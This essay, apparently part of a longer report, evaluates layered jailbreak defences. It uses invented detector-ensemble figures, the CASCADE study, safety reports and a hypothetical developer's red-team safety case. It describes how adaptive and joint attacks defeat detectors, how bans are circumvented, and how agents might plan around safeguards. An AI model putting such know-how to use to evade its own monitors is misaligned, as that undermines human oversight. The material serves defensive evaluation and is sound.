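Suppose an operator protects a chatbot with three detectors, X, Y and Z, under the any-alarm rule. Each has a false-positive rate of 1% on a sample of ordinary customer prompts. Together they block 2.5% of the sample, slightly less than if their false alarms were independent. The figures are invented.

The operator first tries 1,000 published attack prompts. X misses 10% of them, Y misses 12% and Z misses 20%. Multiplying these rates predicts that all three will miss 0.24%, or about 2 prompts, but the count shows that all three missed 30. The operator can claim:

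> An attacker who copied published prompts unchanged got 30 of 1,000 past the ensemble, trying each prompt once. The ensemble blocked 2.5% of ordinary customer prompts.

Next, a test team optimises one attack against each detector separately for each of 200 harmful requests. The table shows how often the attacks succeed, with the rate for the ensemble in the last column.

| Attack aimed at | Scored on X | Scored on Y | Scored on Z | Scored on the ensemble |
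|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92% | 30% | 15% | 9% |
| Y | 25% | 88% | 20% | 7% |
| Z | 20% | 35% | 70% | 10% |

Multiplication fails here too. For attacks aimed at X, it predicts a success rate of 4.1% against the ensemble, less than half the measured 9%. The accurate claim about diversity is:

> An attacker with a full copy of one detector and no access to the other two got past the ensemble on at most 10% of 200 requests. For each request, the attacker could query the copy 5,000 times and try the ensemble once. The ensemble blocked 2.5% of ordinary customer prompts.

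The diagonal shows that no member withstood direct attack. The operator has to report this rather than leave it out:

> An attacker with full knowledge of one detector, and 5,000 queries per request, got past X on 92% of requests, Y on 88% and Z on 70%. Each detector blocked 1% of ordinary customer prompts.

Finally, the team attacks all three detectors together:

> An attacker who knew all three detectors and the rule that combines them got past the ensemble on 64% of 200 requests, with 5,000 queries for each. The ensemble blocked 2.5% of ordinary customer prompts.

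All four statements are true of the same ensemble. A safety case based on the product of the miss rates would put the attacker's chance of success at 0.24%, or about one in 400. Counting the joint misses raises that estimate to 3%, but an informed attacker succeeds 64% of the time.

### Comparing at equal false-positive rates

The ensemble misses 3% of known attacks, while X alone misses 10%, but the ensemble also blocks 2.5% of harmless prompts, two and a half times as many as X. A fair comparison requires lowering a single detector's threshold until it also blocks 2.5% of harmless prompts, then repeating the attacks at the new setting. The table gives the results for X, the best member on known attacks, and Z, the hardest to beat directly.

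| System, blocking 2.5% of harmless prompts | Misses known attacks | Misses attacks by someone with a copy of X | Misses attacks by someone with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ensemble | 3% | 9% | 64% |
| X alone | 3% | 86% | 86% |
| Z alone | 14% | 11% | 48% |

The ensemble no longer has an advantage on known attacks, because lowering X's threshold does just as well. Against an attacker with a copy of X, the ensemble is far better than X and about as good as Z. Against an attacker who knows everything, Z alone is the best of the three.

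This last result is consistent with the strongest-member bound, which compares the ensemble with Z at the same threshold. Z has to run at 1% inside the ensemble to leave room for the other members' false alarms, but it can use the whole allowance on its own. The operator could also divide the allowance unevenly, for instance by giving Z most of it and keeping X for known attacks, and this might do better than all the systems in the table. But each division would have to be tested with new attacks, since an attack optimised against one set of thresholds may be a poor test of another.

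Comparing systems at equal false-positive rates can also favour an ensemble. If X gave some attacks a score near zero, lowering its threshold would barely reduce its misses, and adding Y and Z would be the only way to catch those attacks. The operator has to measure this for each ensemble, using the same harmless prompts for every system in the comparison.

### The CASCADE combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of safeguards at different stages around a language model. Some screened the prompt, some added text to it, and some screened the answer. The study covered 19 attacks and 15 safeguards. Luo and Han first tried the attacks on six models without these safeguards, then ran five effective ones against combinations of safeguards around two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

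The combination recommended for the highest security has two detectors for prompts, a reminder to behave safely and three detectors for answers. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on average. A smaller combination, with two detectors for prompts, two for answers and no reminder, reduced it by 94.6%.

These figures support a claim about known attacks. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against unprotected models, and their procedure does not include re-optimising them for each combination. Two labels in the study could mislead readers on this point. The study calls its attacks "direct" because the attacker types the prompt instead of hiding it in, say, a web page. One of the five attacks is called Adaptive, but the study uses a fixed template and suffix from the published code of the attack's designers.

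Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks that target specific defences. They argue that choosing such attacks could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources. Using the same attacks on every safeguard makes it fairer to rank them on known attacks. But a claim of robustness requires testing each combination against the attack that is worst for it, which may differ between combinations.

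The study is good evidence of its kind because Luo and Han tested the combinations instead of predicting their results. Their figures also show how wrong a prediction could have been. Used individually, three detectors that screen answers reduced attack success by 67.0%, 70.8% and 67.2%. Multiplying the fractions of successful attacks that each let through suggests that 3.2% of the original successes would survive all three, but 13.3% did. This check is rough because the percentages are averages over five attacks and two models, and some attacks are harder to stop than others. For Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard, which screen prompts, the prediction was closer, at 9.2% compared with the measured 13.3%.

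False positives complicate the ranking. In a later test on two newer models, Luo and Han counted how many of 250 harmless prompts each combination rejected.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success, GPT-5.4-mini | Harmless prompts rejected | Reduction in attack success, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors and a reminder | 100.0% | 7.6% | 96.3% | 8.0% |
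| Four detectors | 92.3% | 8.0% | 96.1% | 7.2% |
| Two detectors | 90.4% | 1.2% | 84.8% | 1.2% |

On GPT-5.4-mini, the four detectors scored 1.9 percentage points higher than the pair but rejected almost seven times as many harmless prompts. The pair might have matched them with stricter settings, but the study did not compare combinations at equal false-positive rates. On the Gemini model, the four detectors led by 11.3 points, so they may have a real advantage there. The harmless prompts came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so false-positive rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

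This later test used newer models and mostly new harmful requests, but the same five attacks. It therefore shows that the combinations also work when placed around other models, but not that they stop unfamiliar attacks. The evidence supports the claim that, with four detectors around GPT-5.4-mini, five published attacks succeeded 92.3% less often, and the detectors rejected 8.0% of borderline harmless prompts. The claim would also need to include the conditions that the attacks used between 5 and 80 attempts per request and were not optimised against the safeguards.

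### What official reports and developers claim

Outside its glossary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about layered defences. It concludes that defence in depth "may be needed" because individual safeguards are limited, and warns that monitors and filters are imperfect, especially against attacks optimised to make them fail. Neither statement is a claim that any particular set of layers is robust.

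The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also charts developers' own figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The chart shows how often attacks succeeded within ten attempts on models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The rate fell over time but remained relatively high. Because the chart specifies the target and the number of attempts, it is easier to interpret than a general claim that safeguards have improved. But it measures attacks on each model, so it cannot show how much any layer of defence contributes.

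Developers also endorse defence in depth as a principle, and Dung and Mai cite statements from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* presents Google DeepMind's measures against misuse as building blocks for safety cases, so evidence about how well they work still has to come from tests.

Many developers have published frameworks that list the safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. In the 2026 report's summary, OpenAI's framework requires security controls and safeguards for models with high capabilities. The technology company G42's framework lists prompt filtering, monitoring and simulated attacks at one level, and adds encryption and access controls that require several parties at the next. These are commitments to install and test layers, and the report finds that such frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds.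 So even if a developer published an excellent joint-attack result, readers would often have no limit to compare it with.

Clymer and colleagues come closest to a joint-attack claim, though the developer they describe is hypothetical. Paid testers attack the assembled safeguards, which include refusal training and detectors for both prompts and answers. The developer records how many harmful requests each tester gets answered and how long that takes. The expected attacker is a novice with less than $30,000.

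A second team tests account bans separately, because constant bans would leave the main testers less time to look for weaknesses. When a main tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time the second team needed to get around one. Adding times is safer than multiplying separately measured miss rates, because the number of bans comes from the same attacks that the main testers use against the other safeguards. The result still depends on the second team's competence and on expert judgement about illegal methods that the testers cannot try.

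A safety case of this kind covers only the attacker it names. In September 2026, a UN-appointed scientific panel considered AI agents that evade safeguards on their own. According to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the panel left open whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, and called for assurance that covers both the AI and the system around it. Blocking known attacks would be poor evidence that safeguards could stop such an agent. If the agent could learn how all the safeguards work, the relevant test would be a joint attack on them by an agent at least as capable.

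### What diversity is good for

An ensemble that fails under joint attack may still be useful, since many attackers lack the knowledge or patience to mount one. Diversity offers four practical benefits, and each needs its own evidence.

A diverse ensemble may catch attacks that nobody foresaw. If its members look for different signs of harm, a new method that hides one sign may reveal another. To test this, the operator should freeze the detectors, test them on attack methods that appear afterwards, and report the result for each method separately. Holding back some older methods during development is an easier substitute, provided they are not closely related to the methods the developers used. In both cases, the ensemble should catch more attacks than its best member does at the same false-positive rate.

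Diversity also helps against copied attacks. Many attackers reuse prompts or programs that worked elsewhere, and an ensemble may stop an attack built to fool one popular detector. A safety claim based on this benefit needs a transfer matrix that includes attacks built against detectors outside the ensemble, and an estimate of how many attackers only copy. As with the argument from secrecy, the benefit lasts only while attackers cannot obtain or imitate the ensemble's detectors.

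A third benefit is that if someone publishes a way to beat X, Y and Z may still stop most of the attacks while the operator repairs X. A sudden run of attacks that Y and Z catch but X misses can also alert the operator to a possible new weakness in X. In the invented ensemble, attacks aimed at X succeed only 9% of the time. But if the attempts are independent, an attacker will probably succeed within eight of them, so this protection may not last long without bans or query limits.

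To show that diversity gives enough time for a repair, the operator has to remove X, run a joint attack on Y and Z, and compare how long the attack takes to succeed with how long a repair takes. Clymer and colleagues allow their developer one month to respond. In their simulation, a method that defeats every safeguard appears suddenly, and the risk takes three months to pass the threshold. No safeguard is left to slow attackers down, so the delay comes from the time they need to cause harm. If causing harm took only a few days, a one-month response would be too slow, and the time gained from the remaining detectors would matter much more.

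Diversity can also raise the attacker's costs. Clymer and colleagues have a way to estimate what this is worth. Suppose an attacker would make Q harmful requests a day without safeguards, and getting r requests past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days. The attacker's chance of causing harm after r/Q days without safeguards then becomes the chance after

r/Q + E(r)

days with them. The expected harm over a year is

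a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after t days of work, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to continue.

For example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 50 requests and would make five a day. This takes 10 days without safeguards, or 50 days if evading the safeguards adds another 40. If 80% of attackers would work for 10 days but only 10% would work for 50, the safeguards reduce the number who get all 50 answers by a factor of eight, even though every attacker could eventually succeed.

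To credit this gain to diversity, the operator needs to compare two joint attacks by equally skilled teams, one on the ensemble and one on its best member alone, at the same false-positive rate. If attackers need 38 days against the best member alone and 40 against the ensemble, nearly all the benefit comes from one robust detector. Clymer and colleagues stress that their model is simple and its inputs are very uncertain, so a difference of two days would mean little.

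The effort an attack takes can also drop sharply after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak, a simple method for turning any question into a prompt that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. The first attacker may spend months finding one, but anyone who obtains it afterwards needs almost no effort to use it. Their hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing the safeguards while the system is in use, and lets the testers search for and buy the methods that real attackers could obtain.
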